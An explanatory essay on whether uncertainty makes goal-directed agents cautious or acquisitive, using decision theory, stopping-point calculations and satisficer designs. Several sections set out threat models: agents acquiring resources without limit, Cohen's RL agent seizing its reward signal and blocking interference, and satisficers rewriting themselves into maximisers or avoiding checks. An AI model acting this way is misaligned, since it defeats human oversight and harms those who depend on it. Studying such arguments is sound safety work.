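# Does uncertainty make goal-directed agents more cautious or more acquisitive?

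## What would it mean for uncertainty to make an agent cautious or acquisitive?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence research, an agent is anything that chooses its actions based on the outcomes it expects, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a chess program. Few agents know everything relevant to a choice, and writers disagree about how this uncertainty affects their behaviour. Some argue that an uncertain agent will keep gathering resources long after it could have stopped, while others argue that it will hold back.

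Both arguments sound reasonable in a small case. Suppose the owner of a mountain hut tells a robot to put a hundred logs in the woodshed. The robot carries them in and counts a hundred, but the count could be wrong, perhaps one time in a thousand. A second count would reduce the doubt, a third would reduce it further, and the robot has nothing else to do. A brighter lamp or a second robot would also help with the counting. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) describes an agent that tests finished paperclips in the same way.

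The robot now has two routes to the forest. One is a road it has used all summer, and the other is a footbridge it has never crossed. The bridge would halve the journey but might collapse, so the robot keeps to the road.

Some authors describe both tendencies. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro is best known for arguing that AI systems will seek resources, but in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) he also expected them to deliberate carefully before altering their own software, because a change that subtly shifted their goals would spoil everything they did afterwards. Bostrom, who expects almost any superintelligent agent to accumulate resources, allows that a world government unsure of its own stability might leave some weapons undeveloped. By contrast, *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) traces power-seeking directly to a drive to reduce uncertainty and keep many actions available.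 Laying out the parts of a decision helps show whether these claims conflict.

### The parts of a decision

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how strongly the agent prefers it. Walking dry but burdened with an umbrella scores 5, getting wet scores 0, and walking dry with free hands scores 10. The expected utility of an act is the average of its possible scores, weighted by their probabilities:

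- Take the umbrella: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5
- Leave the umbrella: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

An expected utility maximiser picks the act with the highest expected utility, so this walker takes the umbrella. The sizes of the scores matter as well as their order. If the burdened walk scores 4, the wet one 2 and the free one 8, the walker ranks the outcomes as before, but now leaves the umbrella, because leaving it has an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it has 4.

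Utility is not the same as money. The encyclopedia cites Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 observation that an extra coin is worth less to someone who already has many, so a rich man may sensibly buy a lottery ticket that a pauper should refuse. Utility need not depend on possessions at all. In *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, Schwarz takes a utility function to represent whatever the agent desires, with no substantive limit on its shape or subject. A hermit who judges every outcome by how little he owns can still maximise expected utility, so calling an agent a maximiser doesn't settle whether it is greedy.

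Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, describe the same walk in different terms. Reward is a numerical signal the program receives as it acts, here 5, 0 or 10 at the end of each day, and the program tries to collect as much as possible over time. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each situation. With the first set of scores, leaving the umbrella is worth 10 × (1 − p) when the chance of rain is p, so the best policy is to carry it whenever p is above one half. A world-model is a hypothesis about how actions lead to observations and rewards, such as "dark clouds at breakfast bring rain, and rain soaks anyone without an umbrella". A learner may assign probabilities to several world-models at once.

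Not every agent is an expected utility maximiser. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a companion entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy on rivals to expected utility theory, lists four challenges to the theory, two of which concern uncertainty directly. An agent may have no precise probability for rain, or it may be more averse to risk than the formula permits.

### Comparing an agent with itself

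Attributing a behaviour to uncertainty means comparing it with what the agent would have done without that uncertainty. The comparison should keep the agent's utility function and options the same and change only how uncertain it is. Comparing a cautious agent with a bold one doesn't isolate the effect of uncertainty, because the two may want different things.

A walker who learned the weather each morning would carry the umbrella only on the 60% of days when it rains. A walker who knows only the probability carries it every day, so uncertainty makes carrying more frequent. If the chance of rain were 40%, leaving the umbrella would be worth 6, so the uncertain walker would never carry it, while the informed one would still carry it on 40% of days.

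In other cases, the average outcome changes along with the uncertainty. Suppose a farmer who expects ten sacks of grain hears that the crop may fail and starts to hoard. The news made the harvest less certain, but it also made it smaller on average, and a farmer who knew for sure that a poor harvest was coming would hoard too. To isolate the effect of uncertainty, we have to vary it while keeping the average outcome the same.

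Economists do this with a mean-preserving spread, a change that makes a quantity more uncertain while leaving its average the same. If the farmer has an even chance of five or fifteen sacks instead of a certain ten, the average is still ten. Any resulting increase in how much the farmer stores is therefore due to uncertainty.

The idea comes from Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, who asked when one quantity counts as more uncertain than another with the same average. They considered four answers:

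1. The second quantity equals the first plus noise, where the noise averages zero whatever value the first one takes.
2. No risk-averse agent prefers the second. (A risk-averse agent prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. Its utility curve bends downwards, so each extra sack adds less than the one before.)
3. The second has more weight in its tails, meaning that one could build it from the first by moving probability from the middle towards the extremes.
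4. The second has a larger variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that the first three give the same ordering and that the fourth does not. Their basic spread changes the probabilities of four values. Rasmusen and Petrakis (1992) showed that three values are enough, as in the farmer's case, where all the probability on ten moves out to five and fifteen. They also used this simpler version to correct a mistake in the 1970 proof.

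A comparison of two fields shows why variance fails as a measure of uncertainty. Field A yields eleven sacks in nine years out of ten and one sack in the other. Field B yields eight sacks in four years out of five and eighteen in the other. Both average ten, but B looks riskier because its variance is 16 and A's is 9. Yet a household that can eat only eight sacks a year gets an average of 7.3 useful sacks from A and always 8 from B, so it prefers B. A household that can eat eleven gets an average of 10 from A and 8.6 from B, so it prefers A. Neither field is a mean-preserving spread of the other, so this definition doesn't rank one as more uncertain. As Rothschild and Stiglitz stress, the ordering is only partial, and a claim that "more uncertainty" has some effect may have no clear meaning for pairs like this one.

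Some kinds of uncertainty also have no average to preserve. A bridge either holds or doesn't, and two different goals have no mean. In these cases, as with the walker, we have to compare the uncertain agent with the same agent after it has learned the answer, weighting each possible answer by its probability.

### What an agent can be unsure of

"Uncertainty" covers several kinds of doubt. The robot at the hut could have any of these:

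- Whether it has reached its goal. The count came to a hundred, and counts can be wrong.
- What the goal is. The owner asked for a hundred logs, but perhaps she wanted a warm hut and would have been happy with eighty dry ones.
- How the world works. The footbridge may or may not bear a loaded robot.
- What it will need later. A mild winter takes sixty logs and a hard one takes a hundred and forty.
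- What other agents will do. A neighbour cuts wood in the same forest and may clear it first.

These doubts differ in what would resolve them. Recounting helps with the first but not the second, for which the robot would need to talk to the owner. The robot could test the bridge with a small load. It can read forecasts about the winter, but it will not know the answer until spring. The neighbour is an unusual case because it may be making guesses about the robot, and the robot's actions can change what it does next. An argument about one of these doubts may not apply to another, and one agent can have all five at once.

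An observer's uncertainty about an agent's goals is easy to confuse with the agent's own uncertainty. A stranger in a railway station doesn't know where a traveller is going, though she does, but can guess that she will want to keep her purse. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models an observer's ignorance of an agent's final goals by drawing the agent's utility function at random, without favouring any outcome in advance or ruling out any utility function. The agent itself has one definite utility function and maximises it without doubting what it values. Power-seeking theorems, which concern what most possible goals would favour, also involve a spread of goals across possible agents. Such results can inform an observer's expectations about an unknown agent, but applying them to an agent that is unsure of its own goal requires a further argument.

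### Instrumental convergence

The background to this question is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful, such as survival and resources. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called the resulting tendencies "drives", which appear in advanced AI systems unless something counteracts them. Bostrom named the thesis and gave it its usual wording, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these means. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this wording conflates two claims, since a means can serve most goals without most agents pursuing it. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank because he also cares about fairness and other people.

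The thesis doesn't depend on uncertainty. An agent whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would have a use for another computer even if it had no doubts about anything. Since many agents would gather resources under complete certainty, the question is whether doubt makes them gather more or less.

### Which behaviour counts as which

Here, uncertainty makes an agent acquisitive if the agent gathers more resources, options or influence, or spends more effort, than it would under certainty. It makes the agent cautious if the agent waits or asks more, or more often avoids irreversible, unfamiliar or far-reaching actions.

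Caution and acquisitiveness are separate traits, and an agent can show both at once. A farmer who stores grain because next year is uncertain is acquisitive, because he keeps more grain than he otherwise would. He is also cautious, because he puts off an irreversible act: he can eat the stored grain later, but he can't get it back once he has eaten it. A farmer who stakes his farm on a long-odds bet for a fortune is acquisitive and very incautious. The table sorts some common cases, assuming that the agent does more of each because it is uncertain.

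| Behaviour | Acquisitive? | Cautious? |
|---|---|---|
| Storing grain for an uncertain year | Yes | Yes |
| Staking the farm on a bet for a fortune | Yes | No |
| Keeping to the known road | No | Yes |
| Asking the owner what she meant | No | Yes |
| Recounting finished logs | Yes, in effort | Only if it delays an irreversible step |
| Watching a small fire until sure it is spreading | No | No |

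Doing nothing is not always as safe as it seems. A robot that stays off an untested bridge loses some time, but it can cross tomorrow if the bridge turns out to be sound. A robot that stands in front of a smouldering woodpile until it is certain of the danger may look just as cautious, but it is negligent because it has let an irreversible loss happen.

An agent's motive is also a poor guide to whether it is cautious or acquisitive. Bostrom describes a superintelligence that cares only about its home planet and still harvests resources across the universe, partly to build stronger defences around it. Sending self-copying probes to other galaxies would be far-reaching and very hard to undo, so it counts as acquisitive and not as cautious, even though the aim is protective and one might call it cautious in ordinary speech. Buying a spare generator for the hut's cellar is acquisitive too, but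 it also counts as cautious because the owner can sell the generator again in spring.

Caution and acquisitiveness also come in degrees. Thorstad points out that most people pursue some money, few would commit a serious crime for it, and almost nobody seeks control of the world. A sound argument that doubt leads the robot to count its logs twice may still give no reason to expect it to cut down the whole forest.

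## Does doubt about whether a goal is finished lead to unlimited effort?

The best-known argument that doubt about whether a goal is finished leads to unlimited effort appears in a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will*. Bostrom imagines an expected utility maximiser whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. The agent can't be completely sure that it has finished, because it may have miscounted or a paperclip may not meet the specification, so it keeps testing and correcting any faults it finds. Each batch of tests adds less confidence than the one before, but the agent could always use more resources to run another. Even a goal that sounds tiny could therefore lead an agent to acquire resources without limit.

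Bostrom attaches two conditions. Acquiring the resources must have no downside that matters to the agent, and no other action may have a higher expected utility than further testing. When the second condition fails, the agent stops testing but may still gather resources. For example, once ten batches of tests have made a miscount less likely than a burglary, the agent does better to buy a lock than to test again.

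The agent must also be able to act on what it finds. Bostrom says elsewhere in the paper that information has zero value if it will never affect a decision. If the agent had already posted the paperclips and had no wire left, it could discover a mistake with an eleventh test but could not fix it.

Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, makes the same argument with a scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. In Soares's version, the broom runs a program that looks for actions with a high expected score. The score depends only on whether the cauldron is full, not on how many buckets the broom fetches. But if the broom puts the chance of a full cauldron at 99.9% and has resources to spare, it will look for ways to raise that figure, such as fetching more water in case the cauldron leaks or "full" means slightly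 above the brim.

The broom can still gain at most 0.001 of the value of a full cauldron, but standing still gains nothing. Soares also points out a separate fault in the program: Mickey's score leaves out other things he cares about. The two problems are connected, because a penalty of even 0.002 for a wet floor would exceed everything the broom could still gain, so it would stop at 99.9%. Soares would like a system that doesn't try too hard. One candidate is an agent that accepts any good enough result, though that design has its own difficulties.

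### Where the effort stops

A short calculation shows how much effort a given doubt justifies. Let success be worth 1 and failure 0, and let p be the chance that the finished job contains a fault. A unit of effort is one round of testing and repair. Suppose each round removes the same proportion of the remaining doubt, so that after r rounds the chance of failure is p·exp(−kr). The number k measures how effective a round is; when k is 1, each round leaves about 37% of the doubt that was there before. If a round costs c on the same scale as success, the agent's expected utility is:

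1 − p·exp(−kr) − cr

Another round is worth having as long as it lowers the chance of failure by more than c. The benefit of extra effort, pk·exp(−kr), shrinks as r grows, and it equals c when:

r = (1/k)·ln(pk/c)

If c is at least pk, even the first round isn't worth its price and the best r is zero.

If the chance of a fault is 1% and k = 1, the agent should do 9.2 rounds when the penalty c is one millionth per round, and 23 when it is one trillionth. Making the penalty a million times smaller therefore increases the effort two and a half times. The agent also stops while some doubt remains. At the best r, the chance of failure is c/k, which is one in a million for the larger penalty.

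The answer is very different if returns diminish more slowly. Suppose the chance of failure after r rounds is p/(1 + r). The best r is √(p/c) − 1, which is 99 rounds for the first value of c and about 100,000 for the second.

| Cost of a round | Rounds if failure falls as p·exp(−r) | Rounds if failure falls as p/(1 + r) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0025 | 1.4 | 1 |
| One millionth | 9.2 | 99 |
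| One trillionth | 23 | About 100,000 |

The right-hand column describes an agent that is unsure how good its tests are. Suppose k still averages 1 but can take any value from zero upwards, with probability falling exponentially as k increases, and the agent learns nothing about k along the way. Averaging exp(−kr) over this distribution gives exactly 1/(1 + r). The right-hand column therefore applies a mean-preserving spread to the left-hand one, keeping the tests' average effectiveness the same while making it uncertain.

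This extra doubt can raise or lower effort, depending on the penalty for each round. When the penalty is small, doubt raises effort enormously, because the first nine rounds may have achieved almost nothing and left plenty for the next ninety to remove. When the penalty is 0.0025 per round, doubt lowers effort a little, because the agent can justify only a round or two and they may turn out to be useless.

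If the agent has no doubt, p is zero and so is every entry in the table. Once it has some doubt, the amount has a modest influence on the number of rounds. With a penalty of one millionth per round, raising the chance of a fault from 1% to 50% would increase the rounds from 9.2 to 13.1, or from 99 to 706 with the slower returns. The size of the penalty and the speed at which returns diminish matter far more.

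The effort has no limit only when c is exactly zero. Expected utility then rises towards 1 without reaching it, so another round always helps and no number of rounds is best. Bostrom's first condition describes this case. It is hard to satisfy because testing carries its own risks. A robot that handles logs to count them may knock one into the stream. If each round has a one-in-a-billion chance of permanently ruining the job, c can't fall below one billionth, even for an agent whose only goal is its paperclips. With the faster returns, that agent stops after 16 rounds.

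### How many observations are enough?

Statisticians faced a version of this problem in the 1940s, when Abraham Wald developed sequential testing. In a sequential test, the observer decides after each observation whether to stop or take another, instead of fixing the number in advance.

Suppose the robot at the mountain hut thinks the shed is equally likely to hold 99 or 100 logs. Each count is right nine times in ten, and the errors are independent. A count of 100 multiplies the odds in favour of 100 by nine, and a count of 99 divides them by nine. The best rule is to keep counting until one answer leads the other by a set number of counts. Suppose a wrong conclusion reduces the robot's utility by 1 and each count reduces it by c. If c is one millionth, the best lead is seven, which takes about nine counts on average. If c is one trillionth, the best lead is thirteen, which takes about sixteen.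 As c falls, the average number of counts grows in proportion to the logarithm of 1/c, just as the number of rounds did with the faster returns.

Under Wald's rule, how long an agent works also depends on the evidence. It stops after seven counts in a row that agree but continues longer if the counts contradict each other, so it works longest when it has real grounds for doubt.

The number of checks grows logarithmically only because the robot is choosing between two distinct answers. Suppose it instead has to estimate the woodpile's weight, and its loss is the squared error. Averaging n independent weighings reduces the expected loss in proportion to 1/n. If c is the penalty for each weighing, the best number of weighings grows with the square root of 1/c, so the robot should weigh the pile a thousand times as often when c is a million times smaller. An agent with a goal such as "32 paperclips"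 therefore runs out of useful checks much sooner than one with a goal such as "as close as possible to a tonne".

### Tests that share a flaw

Repeating a test helps only if its errors are at least partly independent. If the robot's camera mistakes a certain shadow for a log, the robot will count 100 logs every time, even though the shed holds only 99.

We can add this to the calculation by writing s for the chance of a fault that every available test would miss. After r rounds the chance of failure is s + (p − s)·exp(−kr), and the best effort is (1/k)·ln((p − s)k/c). If the chance of a fault is 1%, including 0.4 percentage points for faults that no test can detect, the agent with c equal to one millionth does 8.7 rounds and stops with slightly more than a 0.4% chance of failure. If no test can detect any of the possible faults, more testing does not reduce the chance of failure. The agent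 will then run no tests if c is above zero, and if c is zero it has no reason to prefer testing to doing nothing.

Soares writes that, to avoid shared flaws, NASA has had three teams independently write the same piece of software, with the spacecraft following the majority whenever the programs disagree. If each program fails in one situation in a hundred, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together in only about three situations in ten thousand. But the teams work from a single specification, so a mistake in it may appear in all three programs, and the vote will not detect it.

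A robot may keep seeking resources even when its checks share a flaw. If it suspects its camera, it may go to some trouble to get a second camera, or a scale to weigh the whole shed. Even a small chance that the new instrument lacks the old flaw gives the robot a reason to get it. New instruments can't help only when the flaw is in something every test relies on, such as the robot's own arithmetic.

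### Doubt about where reward comes from

*Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) applies the argument to reinforcement learning, where an agent has to learn from experience what earns it reward. Cohen explained the reasoning in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In his example, a magic box displays a number between zero and one for how good the world is, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards as either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. Both explanations fit everything that has happened so far, because the two numbers have always matched.

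The agent could settle the question by holding a piece of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera. It would find that the camera's reading is what counts. From then on, its best plan would be to take control of that reading and keep anyone from interfering. The conclusion rests on six assumptions about the agent and its surroundings:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
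2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information, meaning how much better it can expect to do if it learns something before choosing.
3. It doesn't begin with an overwhelming bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended.
4. Experiments cost it little.
5. Some of the actions open to it would gain it enough power to control its reward.
6. It can beat less capable opponents in any contest that it is possible to win.

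Cohen thinks this outcome is likely in practice. In an article in The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

The argument involves two doubts. The agent can use the piece of paper to settle where reward comes from, perhaps in a minute, but it will always have some doubt about whether reward will continue, since people may move the camera and a comet may strike the building. This second doubt is like the paperclip-maker's, except that it covers the whole future. In Cohen's example, an agent with a one-in-a-million chance of missing maximal reward over the next million years will act to reduce that chance to one in ten million.

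An interviewer asked whether the fear of interruption mainly explained the agent's behavior. Cohen replied that an agent convinced that only the number on the box mattered would be improving the world by definition, though it might still seek power to make sure it succeeded. On this account, the source of reward determines what the agent protects, and the agent puts more or less effort into protecting it depending on the risk of interruption.

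The stopping-point calculation applies here too. Reducing the doubt from one in a million to one in ten million is worth nine ten-millionths of the total reward, so the agent should refuse any plan that sacrifices more reward than that. Cohen told Hear This Idea that people intuitively sense that using energy is bad, but that it is unclear how to build this into an agent. A designer could subtract a penalty for energy use from the reward. However, if the penalty reaches the agent through the signal it has learned to control, the agent also removes the penalty when it seizes the signal.

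Cohen also described how the same agent becomes careful once it is almost certain of maximal reward. It then has little to gain from doing things that nobody has done before, such as taking apart the computer it runs on, and a lot to lose if they go wrong. This is the same risk as in the example of the log in the stream. An agent can therefore put a lot of resources into protecting its reward and still be very cautious about its own hardware.

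### Replies to the reward argument

Cohen concedes that several of the assumptions can fail. For example, an agent has no reason to experiment if it thinks one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about its next five rewards, because the experiment would use up much of the time it cares about. Such short-sighted agents may avoid the problem if they can't interfere with the clock that marks the end of their task. A chess program is another exception. It would assume that it is rewarded for winning, because that hypothesis is far simpler than one about planet Earth and a computer that scores chess games.

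Design may also remove an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward. *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) sets out design principles for doing this. It is compatible with the 2022 paper, which Hutter also co-wrote, because Cohen too has designed an agent that violates the second assumption, and expects the danger mainly from agents that nobody has deliberately built to avoid it.

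A deeper objection is that trained agents may not aim at reward. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Turner argues that training with reward need not produce such an agent. A note added in 2023 limits the essay to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust a policy directly towards actions that earned more reward and don't use a world-model to plan ahead. An agent trained this way might never reason about where its reward comes from, in which case the first assumption would fail.

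Cohen argues that a sufficiently capable agent has to look for evidence of what it should be doing. An agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another must treat some observation, such as the score, as that evidence, and it could tamper with the observation. This shows that the agent needs the evidence, but not that it values the evidence for its own sake. A person who uses a thermometer to keep a room warm doesn't heat the thermometer with a match. Cohen's reasoning applies to an agent that explicitly plans to maximise its reward signal, because the signal is its goal. If training has shaped an agent in some other way, its goal remains an open question.

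The interviewers raised a similar doubt about people. Natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, yet few people make that their aim. Cohen answered that evolution optimises slowly and has not had time to adapt human behaviour to a world with sperm banks. He said better training algorithms would discard such poorly adapted policies much faster.

### Is effort cheap for every agent?

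All these cases depend heavily on c, which Bostrom expects advanced technology to make very small. Once an agent has built and launched one self-reproducing space probe, its descendants can gather resources across much of the universe with almost no further effort from the agent. Expansion could then be worthwhile even if the extra resources had little value, and could continue even as returns declined steeply.

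Impatience would not stop it either. An agent that discounts the future places little value today on what a probe will collect in a hundred million years, but it also discounts the cost of launching that probe by roughly the same factor. The best r depends only on the ratio of pk to c, so shrinking both by the same factor leaves it unchanged.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects to the assumption that effort has a low cost for the agent. "A cost is something you don't want," so anyone who calls an agent's costs low has already assumed something about its desires. Bostrom holds that a highly intelligent agent could want almost anything. If so, nobody can infer from an agent's intelligence alone that it will have little aversion to effort. Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only desire is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would be irrational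 for this agent because it would delay the delivery.

Bostrom uses "cost" to mean inputs such as energy, matter and labour, and technology does reduce how much of these each gain requires. Gallow uses it to mean whatever the agent gives up by its own standards. We can test the claims against each other by splitting c into t, for inputs, and d, for anything else the agent dislikes about the effort, such as delay, mess or simply owning more.

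Suppose the chance of a fault is 1%, k is 1 and d is one ten-thousandth. As technology lowers t from one thousandth to one trillionth, the best amount of effort rises from 2.2 rounds to 4.6, and lowering t further adds almost nothing. If d were zero, the same fall in t would raise it from 2.3 rounds to 23, or from about 2 to about 100,000 with the slower returns. Better technology therefore favours unlimited expansion only if the agent is close to indifferent to everything its effort involves besides the inputs.

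The paperclip-maker and the broom both meet that description, since Bostrom gives his agent no other concerns and Mickey's score depends only on the cauldron. Gallow's objection fails in these cases because someone has already set d to zero, even if only by forgetting to include anything else. The objection does apply when the agent's desires are unknown, since such an agent may dislike delay, clutter, or leaving home more than it values any extra certainty.

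## Would an agent content with "good enough" stop?

The paperclip-maker and the broom keep working because they value any increase in the chance of success, however slight. An obvious remedy is an agent that accepts any result above a set standard. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, proposed such a rule to describe how people choose, and a year later he named it satisficing. Economists usually assumed that people know their options and calculate which is best. Simon saw no evidence that anyone does this in complex choices, so he replaced a fine scale of utilities with two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory.

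In one of Simon's examples, a person selling a house decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer above it. A rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but may have to answer each offer before seeing the next. Simon also expected the seller's standard, which psychologists call an aspiration level, to rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce.

An optimiser that considers the effort of searching may also stop before seeing every option. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, distinguishes this agent from a satisficer, which stops because the best option so far is good enough. The optimiser stops because it no longer expects the benefit of looking further to justify the effort, so it needs an estimate of what it would find. Schmidtz notes that for something like toothpaste, getting that estimate may take more effort than a better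 brand is worth.

Greater uncertainty can make an optimiser wait longer without changing how long a satisficer waits. Suppose one offer for the house arrives each week, equally likely to be any amount from $10,000 to $20,000, and each week of waiting costs $200. An optimiser should hold out for $18,000, because at that price the expected improvement from one more week is exactly $200. The sale takes five weeks on average. If the offers instead range from $5,000 to $25,000, with the same average, the optimiser should hold out for about $22,200. The sale then takes about seven weeks on average, because the seller can refuse the worse offers and still benefit from the better ones. A satisficer who accepts anything above $15,000 waits two weeks on average in both cases.

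A satisficer can still want a lot. Schmidtz gives the example of someone who wants to be a millionaire by thirty. This person may stop after reaching the million, but will want a lot of money until then.

### Three designs that share a name

Writers on artificial agents use "satisficer" for at least three designs. To compare them, suppose an agent has to make nine paperclips and has put ten in a box. It thinks there is a 5% chance that bad wire has made the whole batch worthless.

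- An agent with a threshold on expected utility values every paperclip equally and accepts any plan that yields at least nine on average. It expects 9.5 paperclips, so it can stop.
- An agent with a capped utility maximises its expected score but gets no credit for paperclips beyond the ninth. Its expected score is 0.95 × 9 = 8.55, so it could still gain up to 0.45.
- An agent with a stopping rule checks the batch once, repairs any fault it finds and halts, however much doubt remains.

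Suppose, as in the earlier stopping-point calculation, that each round of checks and repairs leaves about 37% of the previous doubt. The capped agent loses a millionth of a paperclip each round.

| Design | Rounds at 5% doubt | Rounds at 15% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of nine expected paperclips | 0 | 1 |
| Utility capped at nine | 13 | 14 |
| Stop after one check | 1 (1.8% doubt left) | 1 (5.5% doubt left) |

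The capped agent is an expected utility maximiser and behaves like Bostrom's paperclip-maker. The threshold agent is less driven to keep acting, but only because it has a spare paperclip. If the box held exactly nine, any doubt would put the expected number below nine. Checking could not fully restore it, but making a tenth paperclip would, so this agent responds to doubt by producing a surplus.

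### Would a satisficer turn itself into a maximiser?

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, discusses the threshold design, in which an agent with a target of nine paperclips is content once it is 90% sure that it has built ten. It doesn't need to count them obsessively. But Armstrong argues that if the agent can modify itself, becoming a maximiser is an easy way to reach its target.

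A maximiser with the same utility function always makes the choice with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so having a maximiser present is worth at least as much in expectation as having a satisficer present. A satisficer that could reach its target through a complicated plan could instead turn itself into a maximiser and then let the maximiser work out what to do. This may be simpler for an agent that can easily rewrite its own code. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are likely to be as dangerous as maximisers unless their designers rule out every variant of this self-modification.

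A commenter supplied a case in which the satisficer has no other acceptable option. Sally, whose target is nine paperclips, appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those she gets ten. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected total is:

0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5

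A maximiser would refuse the nine and take the ten:

0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9

Only the maximiser reaches the target, so Sally rewrites herself before the coin lands.

The example depends on Sally choosing one move at a time. Other commenters pointed out that an agent choosing a whole strategy in advance could commit to refusing the first prize without rewriting anything. It would act like a maximiser on this show because only one strategy reaches nine. Where several strategies reach the target, it could still settle for one that isn't the best.

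The argument also depends on the definition of a satisficer. If Sally's utility is capped at nine paperclips, she values a prize of ten no more than a prize of nine, and her expected score is 8.5 whether or not she rewrites herself. In reply to a similar objection, Armstrong said that an agent with a capped utility is already a maximiser, and he considered the remaining disagreement to be only about words.

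### Which acceptable option will it choose?

If the losing prize were nine paperclips instead of eight, Sally would reach her target without rewriting herself. She would then have no reason to become a maximiser, but nothing in her design would stop her. This is a deeper problem than the one Armstrong started with, because a threshold rules out unacceptable plans but doesn't determine which acceptable plan the agent will choose.

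Simon had noticed the same gap in chess. A player who finds a forced checkmate usually plays it without looking for another, but if there are several, Simon had no theory to predict which one the player would find first. The choice hardly matters in chess, where any checkmate wins, but it matters more for a robot that has to deliver a hundred logs. The robot could carry them from the woodpile, or it could take over the sawmill and have it deliver a million. Both plans meet the threshold. If most acceptable plans involve gaining power, an agent that picks among them at random will usually gain power. Turner and Tadepalli have studied this possibility in their theorems on satisficers.

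Some natural ways to fill the gap bring back the original problem. If the agent takes whichever acceptable plan is fastest, it is maximising speed and may gather resources to save time. One commenter on Armstrong's essay warned that an agent that works until some test is passed and then halts might build a resource-gathering helper, which could carry on unsupervised after the agent stopped.

Another possible rule is that the agent must never let its expected utility fall below the threshold again. A commenter in the same discussion predicted that an agent with this rule would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it was satisfied. For example, the agent with ten paperclips in the box expects 9.5 paperclips, but a perfect inspection has a 5% chance of revealing that it has none. If it never looks, its estimate stays at 9.5. Under this rule, an agent that is unsure whether it has finished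 the job therefore has a reason not to check.

### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

Two formulas, also from the comments on Armstrong's essay, show how the threshold agent differs from the capped agent. Let x be the number of paperclips and E the average over all possible outcomes. The threshold agent in effect scores a plan by min(E[x], 9), which averages first and then ignores anything above nine. The capped agent scores it by E[min(x, 9)], which ignores anything above nine in each outcome and then averages.

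| Plan | min(E[x], 9) | E[min(x, 9)] |
|---|---|---|
| Nine paperclips for certain | 9 | 9 |
| A 90% chance of a trillion, otherwise none | 9 | 8.1 |
| One chance in 10^100 of 10^101 paperclips | 9 | 9 × 10^-100 |

The last plan almost certainly produces no paperclips, but it produces ten on average, so the threshold agent finds it as acceptable as a plan that is certain to produce nine. An uncapped maximiser would prefer the last plan.

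Removing the cap therefore changes which doubts matter. For an uncapped maximiser with ten paperclips in the box, removing the 5% doubt is worth half a paperclip. Building a new factory with one chance in a trillion of making 10^15 paperclips is worth a thousand. The agent will pursue such possibilities unless it can rule them out or would lose more paperclips in expectation than it gains. Uncertainty about how the world works can therefore make it extremely acquisitive. If utility is capped at nine paperclips, the factory adds at most nine times the probability that it turns a failure into a success. The capped agent may still go to great lengths to reduce small risks to its nine paperclips, but the chance of making more than nine gives it no further reason to act.

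Philosophers use the term fanaticism for letting tiny chances of enormous payoffs decide a choice, and they disagree about whether it is a mistake. Hayden Wilkinson defends it in a 2022 paper about moral value, *In Defense of Fanaticism*. One argument for it starts with a sure benefit. Reducing the probability by 1% and making the benefit ten times larger seems better, and so does repeating the change. After 2,000 such steps, the chance of getting anything is about two in a billion, but if each step is an improvement and "better than" carries over from one step to the next, the final gamble is better than the sure benefit. Wilkinson argues that people who reject this conclusion face worse ones, such as judgements that depend absurdly on tiny differences in probability.

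In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas think that all three options for a theory of choice under risk are uncomfortable. A reckless theory has an agent give up any sure thing for a minute chance of something enormous. A timid theory allows an agent to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The third option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

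The capped agent is timid in this sense because it prefers nine paperclips for certain to a 99.9999% chance of 10^100. That preference is hard to defend as a view about what makes the world better if every paperclip has value. But someone who only wants nine paperclips would choose the same way, so a designer with a limited task need not worry about this objection.

### Choosing at random from the better plans

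A quantilizer settles the undefined choice by making it at random. Jessica Taylor proposed the design at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. The agent starts with a distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks from them at random in proportion to their original probabilities.

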